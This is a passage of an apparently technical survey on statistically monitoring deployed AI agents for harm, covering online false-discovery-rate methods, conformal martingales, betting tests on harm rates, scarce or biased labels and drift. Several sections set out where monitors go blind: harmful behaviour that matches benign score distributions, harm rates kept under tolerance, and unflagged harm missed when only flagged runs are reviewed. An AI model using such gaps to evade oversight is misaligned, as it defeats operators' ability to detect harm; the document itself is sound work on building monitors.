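Reviewers' verdicts could help replenish the error budget. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) modifies LORD++ so that the monitor gets back the test level it used on a run once someone confirms that the run was harmful. A test on a harmful run can't produce a false alarm, so the estimate of false alarms needn't include it. The method also works if feedback arrives late or covers only the runs that triggered alarms.

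The refunds are small when harm is rare. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, tests on harmful runs account for roughly that fraction of the spending, unless they happen to fall just after other alarms. Finding that an alarm was false also doesn't remove the budget it added, because the method's estimate still divides by all alarms, including those known to be false. So a faulty update can still loosen later tests despite this feedback.

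### Evidence from New York taxis

The best-known test of the e-value methods on real data uses the number of taxi passengers in New York, recorded every half hour from July 2014 to January 2015. Annotators marked five unusual periods: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a snowstorm. Zhang and colleagues removed the seasonal pattern and the trend, calibrated on the first 2,000 points and tested the later ones in order. With a 10% target, they counted how many points each method flagged and what share of those fell outside the marked periods.

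| Method | Target | Points flagged | Outside the marked periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-LOND | 10% | 33 | 6.1% |
| e-LORD | 10% | 47 | 8.5% |
| e-SAFFRON | 10% | 46 | 8.7% |
| LORD++ | 20% | 257 | 26.1% |
| SAFFRON | 20% | 595 | 36.1% |
| SupLORD | 20% | 406 | 21.7% |

E-SAFFRON adapts SAFFRON's estimate to e-values. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) introduces SupLORD, which limits both the average share of alarms that are false and the probability that this share exceeds a chosen level.

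The e-value methods stayed within their target and the p-value methods did not, but this is weak evidence about either group. The FDR is an average over many possible streams, so a method that controls it at 20% can still have a false share of 26% on a single stream like this one. The two groups also had different targets and used different statistics, so the table can't be used to compare their power. SAFFRON's 36% is harder to attribute to chance, especially since it also failed in the simulations with correlated data.

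Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, returned to the taxi data with two improvements on e-LOND. The first recovers evidence that e-LOND wastes. If a run needs an e-value of 1,000 and gets 900, e-LOND raises no alarm and the 900 counts for nothing. If it gets 5,000, the excess counts for nothing either. Their donation method passes some of this unused evidence on to the current run. Each earlier run can give up at most 1 unit of its e-value, and earlier alarms must keep enough to remain justified. If the total available, weighted by the $\gamma$ values, is $\bar W_t$, the test level becomes

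$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)}{1 - \min\left(\alpha\,(R_{t-1}+1)\,\bar W_t,\; 1\right)}.$$

This level is never lower than e-LOND's. The second method, closed e-LOND, checks the new alarm against every possible set of harmless runs. It also improves on e-LOND, but it took on the order of an hour for the longest simulated streams of up to 3,000 tests, while the donation method took milliseconds.

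On the taxi data, e-LOND flagged 8 half-hour points inside the marked periods, closed e-LOND flagged 10 and the donation method flagged 16. There were only five separate events, so some of these points belong to the same event. The counts leave out any points flagged outside the marked periods. Xu and colleagues describe the annotations as incomplete. They also describe the e-values as empirical proxies, because they estimated the underlying distributions from the data. They present the result as an illustration, not a check of their theorem.

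Donation helps most when there have already been alarms. Before the first one, $\bar W_t$ can't exceed 1, so with a 10% target the method lowers the required e-value by at most 10%. The thousandth quiet run still needs an e-value of at least 14.8 million. After many strong alarms, the denominator can reach zero. If the first ten runs all have enormous e-values, the eleventh triggers an alarm regardless of its own evidence. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because one false alarm in eleven is below 10%. A safety team would probably want to add a minimum e-value.

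### What a low FDR costs when harm is rare

A 10% FDR is hard for any method to reach when few runs are harmful. In the million-run example, a monitor with 80% power raises 80 true alarms, so it can raise only about nine false ones, a false alarm rate of about nine in a million. To certify that rate for a fixed threshold with 95% confidence, a team needs about 337,000 harmless calibration runs, none of which score above the threshold.

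Online procedures also need many calibration runs. With $n$ calibration runs, a rank-based p-value can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, so a p-value of nine in a million requires at least 112,000 runs. LORD++ can require far more. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, the first harmful run arrives after about 10,000 runs on average. By then the test level is about 1.6 in ten million, and a p-value that small requires more than six million calibration runs.

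With a more realistic 999 calibration runs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The default version of LORD++ starts at a test level of 0.0025, but the level drops to about 0.0005 on the second run, so a monitor that doesn't raise an alarm on the first run can never raise one.

E-values calibrated in a similar way have the same limitation. Xu and colleagues describe one that compares a new observation's score with the scores in the calibration set, and its maximum value is $n+1$. With 999 calibration runs, the maximum is 1,000, and e-LOND's threshold is higher than this from the eighth run on if there have been no alarms. E-values built by multiplying bets across the steps of a run can grow much larger, but they rely on the assumed flag rate for harmless steps. A small error in that rate matters a great deal when an alarm has to be a one-in-a-million event.

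The shared budget suits ordinary failures better than rare harms. Suppose 20% of an agent's runs fail and the monitor detects 80% of those failures. A 10% FDR then allows a false alarm rate of about 2.2% among successful runs, and a team can certify that rate with 134 successful runs. Alarms also come often enough to keep refilling the budget. When a harm occurs once in 10,000 runs, most monitoring takes place during long stretches with few alarms, where these procedures are weakest.

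## What should count as normal: unchanged behaviour or tolerable harm

A monitor raises an alarm when it rejects a null hypothesis, so its usefulness depends on which hypothesis it tests. Most of the methods described so far use the null hypothesis that harmless runs still look the way they used to. The alternative is to let behaviour change freely and test only whether the rate of harm has stayed within a limit.

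Suppose a company has used an agent for coding and now also has it process invoices. The invoice runs are longer, use different tools and get higher monitor scores, but they do no harm. A test of the null hypothesis that nothing has changed should reject it, because the agent's behaviour has changed. The resulting alarm isn't false in the statistical sense, but the person who investigates it finds an agent doing what it was told to do.

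### Betting that something has changed

Conformal test martingales are the purest test of this kind. They react to any departure from exchangeability and need no model of what normal scores look like. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed using them to decide when to retrain a machine-learning system. The construction has three steps:

1. Give every run a score as it arrives, with higher scores for stranger runs.
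2. Turn each score into a p-value by ranking it among all the scores so far. For run $t$ with score $s_t$,

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t : s_i > s_t\} + u_t\,\#\{i \le t : s_i = s_t\}}{t},$$

where $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the runs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

3. Bet against that evenness. Any payoff function $h(p)$ that is never negative and has an average of 1 over the interval from 0 to 1 is a fair bet, so the product of the payoffs is a test martingale, with the usual alarm at $1/\alpha$.

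*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses bets of the form $h(p) = 1 + b(p - 0.5)$, where $b$ is $-1$, 0 or 1. With $b = -1$, each unit bet pays back almost 1.5 when the p-value is near 0 and about 0.5 when it is near 1. Suppose the agent has completed 200 coding runs, and every invoice run scores higher than all of them, so the invoice runs have p-values near 0. A gambler who starts with 1 unit when the invoices arrive and keeps making this bet will have more than 20 units after about eight invoice runs, enough to set off an alarm at the 5% level. Practical versions split the money over several bets and leave some of it unbet.

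The evidence then fades as invoice runs join the reference scores. After 200 invoice runs, half of the scores come from invoices, and a typical new invoice run has a p-value of about 0.25. After 1,800, that p-value is about 0.45, and the bet earns almost nothing. Invoices now count as normal, as they would under a moving baseline.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether a better score would help, using one that reflected how well a classifier had done on each case, calculated from the true labels. In two simulations, the mix of cases drifted equally slowly, but the classifier's accuracy stayed within its tolerance in one and fell well below it in the other. Across 50 repetitions of each, the martingales behaved similarly. The only drift they consistently detected was a sharp one that lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. When the harmful conditions were present from the first observation,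 the martingales didn't grow at all, because data that are bad in the same way throughout are still exchangeable.

*PITMonitor*, the method in *When Your Model Stops Working*, has that last property by design. It tests whether the relationship between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes has stayed the same, so a model that has always been overconfident satisfies its null hypothesis. This test is reasonable if somebody has already decided that the model's initial state is acceptable, but it would be the wrong one for an agent that has been leaking customer data since its first day.

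Tests of "nothing has changed" have one good use in agent monitoring, which is to show when a fixed threshold may need recalibrating. Their alarms should go to whoever maintains the monitor, not to the people who investigate harm.

### Two worlds that look the same

A better test can't solve this problem if the data don't distinguish harmless novelty from harm. For example, an agent might have a new tool and all its runs might be harmless, or an attacker might have taken over the agent and its runs might do harm. If the stream of scores has the same probability distribution in both cases, no test based on those scores can tell them apart.

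A monitor's decision depends only on the scores it receives and perhaps on some random numbers of its own. The probability of an alarm must therefore be the same in both worlds:

$$P_{\text{harmful}}(\text{alarm}) = P_{\text{harmless}}(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha.$$

The left-hand side is the monitor's power. A monitor with a false alarm rate of at most 5% in the harmless world detects the attack at most 5% of the time. Ignoring the scores and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time would do at least as well.

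The argument applies to fixed thresholds, moving baselines, e-values and error budgets alike. If the worlds differ slightly, let $d$ be the largest difference between them in the probability of any event the monitor can observe. Power is then at most $\alpha + d$, so with a 5% false alarm limit and $d = 0.1$ it can't exceed 15%. Accumulating evidence is worthwhile because small differences can add up over a long stream, and $d$ can approach 1. If no observable event differs in probability, $d$ stays at 0 and more data of the same kind don't help.

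To tell harmful behaviour from tolerable behaviour, a monitor needs information that differs between the two. In the earlier example of a coding agent told to "clean up old branches", the command that deletes branches from the shared server is identical whether or not the user wanted it, so a monitor that reads only commands can't tell the cases apart. A monitor that also reads the user's request might be able to, and a person can find out by asking the user. A team therefore needs either labels, meaning later judgements of which runs did harm, or a score and an assumption it can defend about how that score relates to harm.

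### Putting the limit on harm

With labels, the null hypothesis can be that the rate of harm never exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$. Podkopaev and Ramdas test a version of this in which the limit is the original risk plus a tolerance. They calculate an upper confidence bound on the risk from labelled data collected before deployment. During deployment they keep updating a lower bound on the average risk so far, which they construct so that it holds at all times simultaneously. The alarm goes off when

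$$\text{lower bound on current average risk} > \text{upper bound on original risk} + \text{tolerance}.$$

If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the distribution keeps drifting, but the proof for that case assumes that observations are independent.

Their image experiments show that how strange an input looks is a poor predictor of harm. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then fed it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag, and monitored for a 10-point rise in its error rate. The shifted digits look the least damaged to a person, but only shifting consistently raised the error rate by that much. In another test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently raised the error past the limit.

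But an average over the whole deployment is slow to reflect new harm. Suppose the limit is 10%, and an agent does harm in 2% of its first 10,000 runs and 30% of the runs after that. The average doesn't pass 10% until after 4,000 more runs, about 1,200 of them harmful. Until then, the null hypothesis is still true, so rejecting it would be a false alarm.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore apply the limit at every moment. Let $z_t$ be the loss from run $t$, such as 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a harmless one. Their null hypothesis is

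$$\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid \text{everything before run } t] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In the example, this becomes false with the first run after the jump. It also needs no assumption that runs are independent.

Which version is better depends on the harm. In their work on prediction-powered risk monitoring, Zhang and colleagues keep the running average because they want to detect persistent deterioration rather than a momentary violation. That suits an agent that sometimes gives poor answers, where one bad hour in a good month may not justify retraining, but it is much less suitable for one that can delete data. Under the stricter version, if an agent does its riskiest work every night and harm then rises predictably to 12%, it violates a 10% limit every night, even if the daily average has been 4% for years. The team must then either set the limit for the riskiest period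 or monitor that work separately.

### A bet on the rate of harm

To test the limit at every moment, Timans and colleagues start with 1 unit of wealth and multiply it after each labelled run:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - \varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The gambler must choose the bet size $\lambda_i$ before seeing $z_i$. If the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda_i$ isn't negative, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so wealth isn't expected to grow. The smallest possible factor is $1 - \lambda_i\varepsilon$, which occurs when a run does no harm, so keeping $\lambda_i$ below $1/\varepsilon$ keeps wealth above zero. These two facts make $M_t$ a valid betting process, so limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% again means raising the alarm when wealth reaches 20.

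With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a constant bet of 2, a harmful run multiplies wealth by $1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 2.8$, and a harmless one by $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. Two harmful runs at the start bring wealth to 7.84, and a third brings it to 21.95, which triggers the alarm. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent's tools, tasks or typical scores.

The size of the bet determines which violations the monitor can catch. With a bet of 2, wealth tends to grow only if more than about 18% of runs are harmful, so a rate of 15% would probably go unnoticed even though it is over the limit. For a true harm rate $r$, the bet with the fastest expected growth in the logarithm of wealth is

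$$\lambda = \frac{r - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)}.$$

A bet of 2 is ideal for detecting a harm rate of 28%, which takes roughly 24 labelled runs. For a harm rate of 15%, the ideal bet is 0.56 and detection takes about 245 runs. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that their method's expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger. This suits a safety monitor, because detection is slowest when the excess harm is smallest.

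A long safe period slows a constant bet here as it did in the flag example: after 100 harmless runs, the alarm takes 25 harmful runs in a row instead of three. Timans and colleagues derive a worst-case delay of order

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta) + T}{\lambda\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the false alarm limit, $T$ is the time at which the violation begins and $\mu$ is the amount by which harm exceeds the limit. The later the shift, the longer the possible delay.

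In practice, the bet depends on the estimated loss. It is zero while that estimate is at or below $\varepsilon$, so wealth doesn't drain away, but the estimate can lag. After 1,000 harmless runs, it takes 112 consecutive harmful runs to push an average over the whole history above 10%, but only six to do the same to an average over the last 50 runs. Choosing bets from a short window doesn't endanger the false alarm guarantee, because each bet still depends only on the past, but removing old losses from the wealth itself would endanger it.

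### What control of false alarms costs in delay

Timans and colleagues tested the process on an image classifier that flags pictures unlike those it was trained on. The familiar pictures showed animals and vehicles, and the outliers showed house numbers. The share of outliers rose in steps of five percentage points. They monitored about a hundred possible flagging thresholds at once, with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 10% limit on false alarms. For comparison, they also raised an alarm whenever the average error went above 10%, with no allowance for chance.

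| Data used | Plain average: mean delay | Plain average: thresholds with too many false alarms | Betting: mean delay | Betting: thresholds with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 408 steps | 4% | 563 steps | 0% |
| Last 200 steps | 180 | 4% | 355 | 0% |
| Last 50 steps | 77 | 71% | 349 | 0% |
| Last 10 steps | 37 | 73% | 394 | 0% |

Premature alarms count as negative delays here, which makes the plain average look better than it should. Even so, reliable control clearly lengthens the delay. With a window of 50, betting took more than four times as long. It produced no false alarms although the limit allowed 10%, so some of that delay was probably unnecessary. Averaging ten labelled pictures at each step cut the delay from 349 steps to 176, but required about five times as many labels before the alarm. A more conservative betting process, similar to one that Podkopaev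 and Ramdas use for their bounds, needed more than 800 steps with one picture per step.

Their satellite-image experiment used a naturally occurring shift. They trained a classifier to recognise 62 types of building and land use in images from 2002 to 2012, then monitored it on images from the next five years, with 365 steps per year. The classifier gave a set of possible answers for each image, and a set without the right answer counted as an error. With a one-year window, the betting method took 239 steps on average to detect a violation. The plain average took 137, but again raised too many false alarms at a few thresholds. With ten images per step, the delays were 81 and 58 steps. Errors fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply, so a detector of any change could have raised an alarm while errors were falling.

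None of these experiments involved agents, and all of them supplied a correct label immediately after every prediction.

### Forgiving only some kinds of change

A compromise between "nothing has changed" and "harm is within its limit" is to list the acceptable kinds of change and raise an alarm about any others. Prinster and colleagues do this for changes in the mix of inputs. For example, their null hypothesis allows some of an agent's tasks to become more or less common, as long as the outcomes for each kind of task follow the same distribution as before.

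They adjust the p-values by giving each past score a weight $w_i$, with more weight for inputs that have become more common:

$$p_t = \sum_i w_i \bigl[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_t\} + u_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_t\}\bigr].$$

Suppose the past data consist of 90 coding runs with low scores and 10 invoice runs with high scores, and invoices now make up half of the work. A new invoice run that scores higher than half of the old invoice runs has an ordinary p-value of about 0.05, and enough runs like it would set off an alarm. Weighting the old invoice runs to make up half of the total raises that p-value to about 0.25, and the p-values across all new runs are evenly spread again. But if invoice runs start going wrong in a new way, their scores will exceed those of earlier invoice runs and the bets will win.

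WATCH estimates the weights itself. It runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, and when that martingale detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from the classifier's output. The two martingales together also suggest the cause of a shift. If only the input martingale grows, the shift is probably benign. If only the main martingale grows, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both grow, the new inputs are probably too different for reweighting to work.

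Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in a medical expenses data set after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The prediction ranges still contained the true answer at least as often as intended, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the reweighted one did not. On photographs, the ordinary version quickly raised an alarm about slight brightening that affected fewer than half of the images, whereas WATCH raised none until the corruption was at its most severe level and affected 70% of them.

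WATCH was also fast when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. With the probability of ever raising a false alarm capped at 1%, it needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations on three data sets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk test. When both methods instead controlled the average time between false alarms, the difference was much smaller, and on one data set it vanished. WATCH is faster partly because it needs to show only that something has changed, while a risk test has to show that the error rate has gone up. An update that made an agent better at every task would therefore also violate WATCH's null hypothesis.

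WATCH performs worst when an agent starts using a brand-new tool. Reweighting needs some past runs that resemble the new ones, and a brand-new tool has none, so WATCH will probably raise an alarm even if the tool is harmless.

The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption. They stated that weighted p-values are independent under the null hypothesis, as the betting guarantee requires, but in a counterexample with three observations, the third p-value depends on the second even though each is evenly distributed. The corrected theorem adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which means that once you know which observations have occurred, their order must give no further information about the next one. Prinster and colleagues note that this condition holds automatically under the input-shift hypothesis they test in practice, so their experiments stand. The correction matters for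 extending the theory to agents with memory, because order affects what an agent does next if its newest memory overrides its older ones.

A team can also write down a whole set of acceptable behaviours. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, take as their null hypothesis that, at every step, the probabilities of what happens next lie somewhere within such a set. A bet is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 for every member of the set. In their example, a simulated agent tries to move right, and the model allows it to succeed between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure has an expected payoff of at most

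$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995,$$

so it is fair. If a wind raises the success rate to 95%, the expected payoff is 1.065 and wealth grows. They prove that, for a broad class of such sets, any valid monitor can be matched or beaten by one that bets.

The same idea could protect the flag-counting monitor described in "The case for accumulating evidence with e-values" from some benign shifts. If the team accepts a flag rate of up to 10% in harmless runs instead of 5%, each flag multiplies wealth by 4 instead of 8, and reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes three early flags instead of two. A new tool that doubles the flag rate no longer breaks the guarantee. But the two-worlds argument still applies, and every harmful agent whose flag rate is below 10% now counts as normal.

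### Labels that are scarce, biased or late

Checking whether harm exceeds a limit takes many labels when harm is rare. Suppose the limit is two harmful runs in 10,000 and the true rate is four. Even with the ideal bet, reaching the alarm threshold of 20 takes about 39,000 labelled runs, of which about 16 are harmful. If the rate jumped to 1%, it would take only about 100 labelled runs. Monitoring the rate of rare harm is therefore practical for detecting large, sudden increases, but detecting small ones requires a very large number of labels.

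Zhang and colleagues stretch a small number of labels by adding a model that guesses the rest. In its simplest form, their estimate of the current risk is

$$\hat R = \underbrace{\text{average guessed loss}}_{\text{unlabelled cases}} + \underbrace{\text{average (true loss} - \text{guessed loss)}}_{\text{labelled cases}}.$$

If the guessing model flags 12% of the unlabelled runs as harmful, and flags 11% of the labelled runs where people find 8% harmful, the estimate is $12 + 8 - 11 = 9\%$. This correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the guesses are. Better guesses make the estimate less variable, which tightens the bounds and raises the alarm sooner. The method also uses recent data to adjust how much it relies on the guesses.

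One test of the combined method used a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 guessed ones at each step. From step 200, the test included questions that were too hard for the model, and the average risk crossed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at around step 500, while a version using only the true labels did so at around step 530, so the guessed labels removed only a small part of the delay. The choice of guessing model made a larger difference, with average alarm times ranging from step 509 for the weakest of five models to step 450 for the strongest. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the combined method and step 800 with only the true labels. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the whole test. The default setting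 in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have lengthened the delays.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do without labels during deployment. They train a second model to predict where the main model makes large errors, and use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off above which it flags a case. In terms of agents, their reasoning starts from the inequality

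$$P(\text{harmful}) \ge P(\text{flagged}) - P(\text{flagged but harmless}).$$

The monitor can measure how often it flags runs overall but not how often it flags harmless ones, so it uses the rate for harmless runs from the calibration data. The false alarm guarantee requires that the actual rate for harmless runs, averaged over the deployment so far, never rise above that calibration rate.

A harmless new tool is most likely to break that assumption. Suppose that 5% of runs were flagged during calibration, including 1% that were flagged but harmless. If the flagged share later rises to 15%, the method assumes that harmless flagged runs are still at most 1% of all runs, and concludes that at least 14% of runs are harmful, before allowing for chance. If the tool merely makes harmless runs look suspicious, the real figure may still be 4%. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that their assumption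 always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in tests on four data sets, including house prices and bicycle rentals. They trained the main models on data with certain groups mostly removed, then gradually brought those groups back. The error predictors were weak, but the share of flags that were wrong usually stayed below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. In these tests, errors were concentrated in recognisable groups, which may not be the case when an agent gets a new tool.

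In many companies, people label only the runs that the monitor has already flagged. The correction in Zhang and colleagues' method then fails, because it assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. Labelling only flagged runs can also completely hide a rise in harm. Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 runs a day. The monitor flags 200, of which 100 are harmful, and 98 of the other 9,800 are harmful too. Reviewers find that half of the flagged runs are harmful and that these make up 1% of all runs, while the true rate of harm is just under 2%. If a new kind of attack raises the number of unflagged harmful runs from 98 to 490, the true rate rises to 5.9%, but both of the reviewers' figures stay the same.

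Reviewers can fix this by also auditing a random 2% of the unflagged runs. They would then read 196 more runs a day and should find about two harmful ones a day before the attack and ten a day after it. Each harmful run found this way counts as 50, because it represents 50 runs with the same chance of selection, and unflagged runs that nobody audits count as zero. The expected loss then equals the true rate of harm, so the betting process of Timans and colleagues is still fair. However, a team should make smaller bets, because a single harmful run found in the audit now changes the wealth so much.

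Late labels delay the alarm by at least as long as they take to arrive. They can also bias it if harmful runs get their labels sooner than harmless ones. For example, a customer may complain about a wrong payment within an hour, while the company treats a payment as correct only after 30 days without a complaint. A monitor that updates its wealth as each label arrives would count many harmful runs before the harmless ones, and could raise a false alarm about an agent that is well within its limit. Processing the labels in the order of the runs avoids this, but delays the alarm until the slowest label arrives.

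## Which guarantees survive when the distribution keeps changing

Operators can check an e-value monitor at any time, and act on what they see, without raising the chance of a false alarm above its limit. This guarantee covers only the timing of the checks, so operators need a separate one for changes in how harmless runs behave.

A test martingale, as Ramdas and colleagues define it, tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets against one particular description of harmless behaviour. To cover several descriptions at once, the gambler plays a separate game against each and reports only the lowest wealth. The resulting false-alarm guarantee holds at any stopping time, but it can fail if a harmless agent fits none of the descriptions.

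Dubey and Huo tested both kinds of validity on simulated streams from a question-answering service. The service returns a set of possible answers, and a miss is a set that lacks the correct one. Each monitor was allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors, with thresholds set for 5,000 questions, raised false alarms on 19% to 27% of streams when monitoring continued to 20,000. A conformal test martingale raised them on 1.5%. But when Dubey and Huo changed the scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged, the martingale raised alarms on 14%, 96% and 97% of streams. A monitor that bet directly on the rate of misses raised alarms on 0.3%.

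| Method | Promise | Assumption about harmless runs | What remains if they drift | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, conformal risk control | False alarm rate within its limit, averaged over calibration sets | Exchangeable with the calibration runs | The limit plus the size of the shift | Before deployment |
| Fixed threshold, order statistic | False alarm rate within its limit for almost every calibration set | Independent draws from the calibration distribution | The limit plus the size of the shift | Before deployment |
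| Sliding control chart | A known false alarm rate per reading | Independent readings that follow a bell curve | Extra alarms until the window refills | None |
| Adaptive conformal inference | A long-run false alarm rate close to the target | None | The full promise, which covers only the long-run average | Throughout deployment |
| Test martingale, alarm at 1/α | At most a chance α of ever raising a false alarm | Every bet is fair, whatever came before | A weaker limit, or none | None, if the team knows how harmless runs score |
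| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | Same as the order statistic | Same as the order statistic | The limit plus the size of the shift | Before deployment |
| E-detector | An average wait of at least 1/α steps for a false alarm | Every bet is fair, whatever came before | A shorter guaranteed wait | None, if the team knows how harmless runs score |
| LORD++ and SAFFRON | FDR within its target | Valid p-values that are independent or positively dependent | No proven limit | Before deployment |
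| e-LOND and e-LORD | FDR within its target | E-values that average at most 1 (for e-LORD, given earlier alarms) | The target times the e-values' highest average | Depends on the e-values |
| Bet on the harm rate | At most a chance α of ever raising a false alarm | Harm stays within its limit | The full promise | Throughout deployment |

Only adaptive conformal inference and the bet on the harm rate keep their full guarantees when harmless behaviour drifts, and both need labels throughout deployment. The bet's guarantee can still hold when guesses replace some of the labels. When Zhang and colleagues replaced some labels this way for a question-answering model, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step.

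A monitor that must tolerate drift will also miss some harm. *The Price of Self-Calibration* proves that if a monitor keeps its false alarm rate within α whenever harmless scores drift by at most $v$ per step, its worst-case detection rate is also at most α for a fault that moves scores by up to $2v$ per step. In that case, harmless drift lowers the scores by $v$ per step while the fault raises them by $2v$, so they rise by $v$ overall, which harmless drift alone could also cause. Like the two-worlds argument, the proof covers every decision rule, including betting.

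### How far a fixed threshold can slip

For a fixed threshold, the damage depends on how far the highest scores of harmless runs have moved. The previous section measured the gap between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Statisticians call this the total variation distance, $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$. An alarm on a harmless run is one such event, so

$$\text{new false alarm rate} \le \text{old false alarm rate} + d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}).$$

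Here $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the distributions of a harmless run's highest score. If these scores kept the same distribution, an agent could take on entirely new work without affecting the guarantee.

Suppose a threshold has a 5% false alarm rate, and then 3% of harmless runs start using a new tool that always triggers an alarm. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions of harmless runs is at most 0.03, so the new false alarm rate is at most 8%. The exact rate is $0.97 \times 5\% + 3\% = 7.85\%$.

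The same shift does far more damage when the limit on false alarms is strict. In the earlier example of a million runs, 100 of them harmful, half the alarms were true at a false alarm rate of 0.008%. If one harmless run in a thousand uses the new tool, the rate rises to about 0.11%, and only 7% of the alarms are true.

A team can rarely calculate the distance in advance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proves the same bound for prediction sets and describes estimating the distance as impractical without the two distributions' densities. The bound is easier to use in reverse. If a threshold's true false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12%, the distribution of harmless scores must have moved by at least 0.07.

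The simple bound assumes that all the calibration runs came from one distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the calibration data drift too. The team gives each calibration run $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, usually with lower weights for older runs. Let $S$ be the sequence of all the scores, including the new run's, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the same sequence with the new run and run $i$ swapped. Restated for false alarms, their result is

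$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(S, S^{(i)})}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

If the runs are exchangeable, a swap doesn't change the joint distribution, so the extra term is zero. If they are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of run $i$ and the new run. Setting every weight to 1 gives a bound for the ordinary conformal threshold.

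Suppose harmless behaviour moves by at most $\varepsilon$ per run, and each calibration run's weight is $\rho$ times that of the next more recent one. The extra term is then at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1 - \rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, that is two percentage points. If behaviour instead changed abruptly $k$ runs ago, the extra term is at most $\rho^k$, which is about 37 percentage points after 100 runs and 5 after 300.

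Forgetting old runs faster tightens both bounds but leaves fewer effective calibration runs. Even with an unlimited history, the threshold is finite only if $1 - \rho \le \alpha$. A 0.1% limit therefore requires $\rho$ to be at least 0.999, and the same slow drift could then add 20 percentage points. The extra term stays no larger than the limit only if behaviour moves by at most $\alpha^2/2$ per run, which is one part in two million for a 0.1% limit. Recency weights are therefore practical only for loose limits.

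Barber and colleagues tested the weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a target error rate of 10%. The error rate was 14.8% without weights and 11.0% with them. In a simulation with two abrupt changes, weighting reduced the error rate from 16.5% to 11.6%. They also point out that if new data are nothing like the old data, no method can guarantee its error rate without further assumptions.

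### When harmless steps look twice as suspicious

An error in the assumed behaviour of harmless runs affects every bet a test martingale makes. In the flag example, where the monitor expected flags on 5% of harmless steps and 40% of harmful ones, a flag multiplied wealth by 8 and a quiet step by 0.632. Suppose a harmless new tool doubles the harmless flag rate to 10%. The expected multiplier per step is now

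$$0.10 \times 8 + 0.90 \times 0.632 = 1.37.$$

*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) proves a general bound for bets that are only approximately fair. Here the bound multiplies the false alarm limit by 1.37 at every step, so the limit exceeds 100% after ten steps.

A better bound comes from raising the wealth to a power less than 1, which shrinks the large gains more than the small ones. With a power of 0.507, the new expected multiplier is

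$$0.10 \times 8^{0.507} + 0.90 \times 0.632^{0.507} = 0.287 + 0.713 = 1.$$

If steps are independent, the transformed wealth is therefore a test martingale again. The original wealth reaches 20 exactly when the transformed wealth reaches $20^{0.507} = 4.57$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever does is at most $1/4.57$, or about 22%, compared with the 5% the team intended.

E-detectors lose protection in a similar way. Because $(M+1)^{0.507}$ is never more than $M^{0.507} + 1$, the transformed Shiryaev–Roberts total grows by at most one per step on average. A detector with a threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees an average wait of only $1{,}000^{0.507}$, or about 33 steps, before a false alarm.

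| Harmless flag rate | Expected multiplier | Power that restores a martingale | Limit on ever raising a false alarm | Guaranteed average wait (e-detector, threshold 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as assumed) | 1.00 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 steps |
| 6% | 1.07 | 0.877 | 7% | 428 steps |
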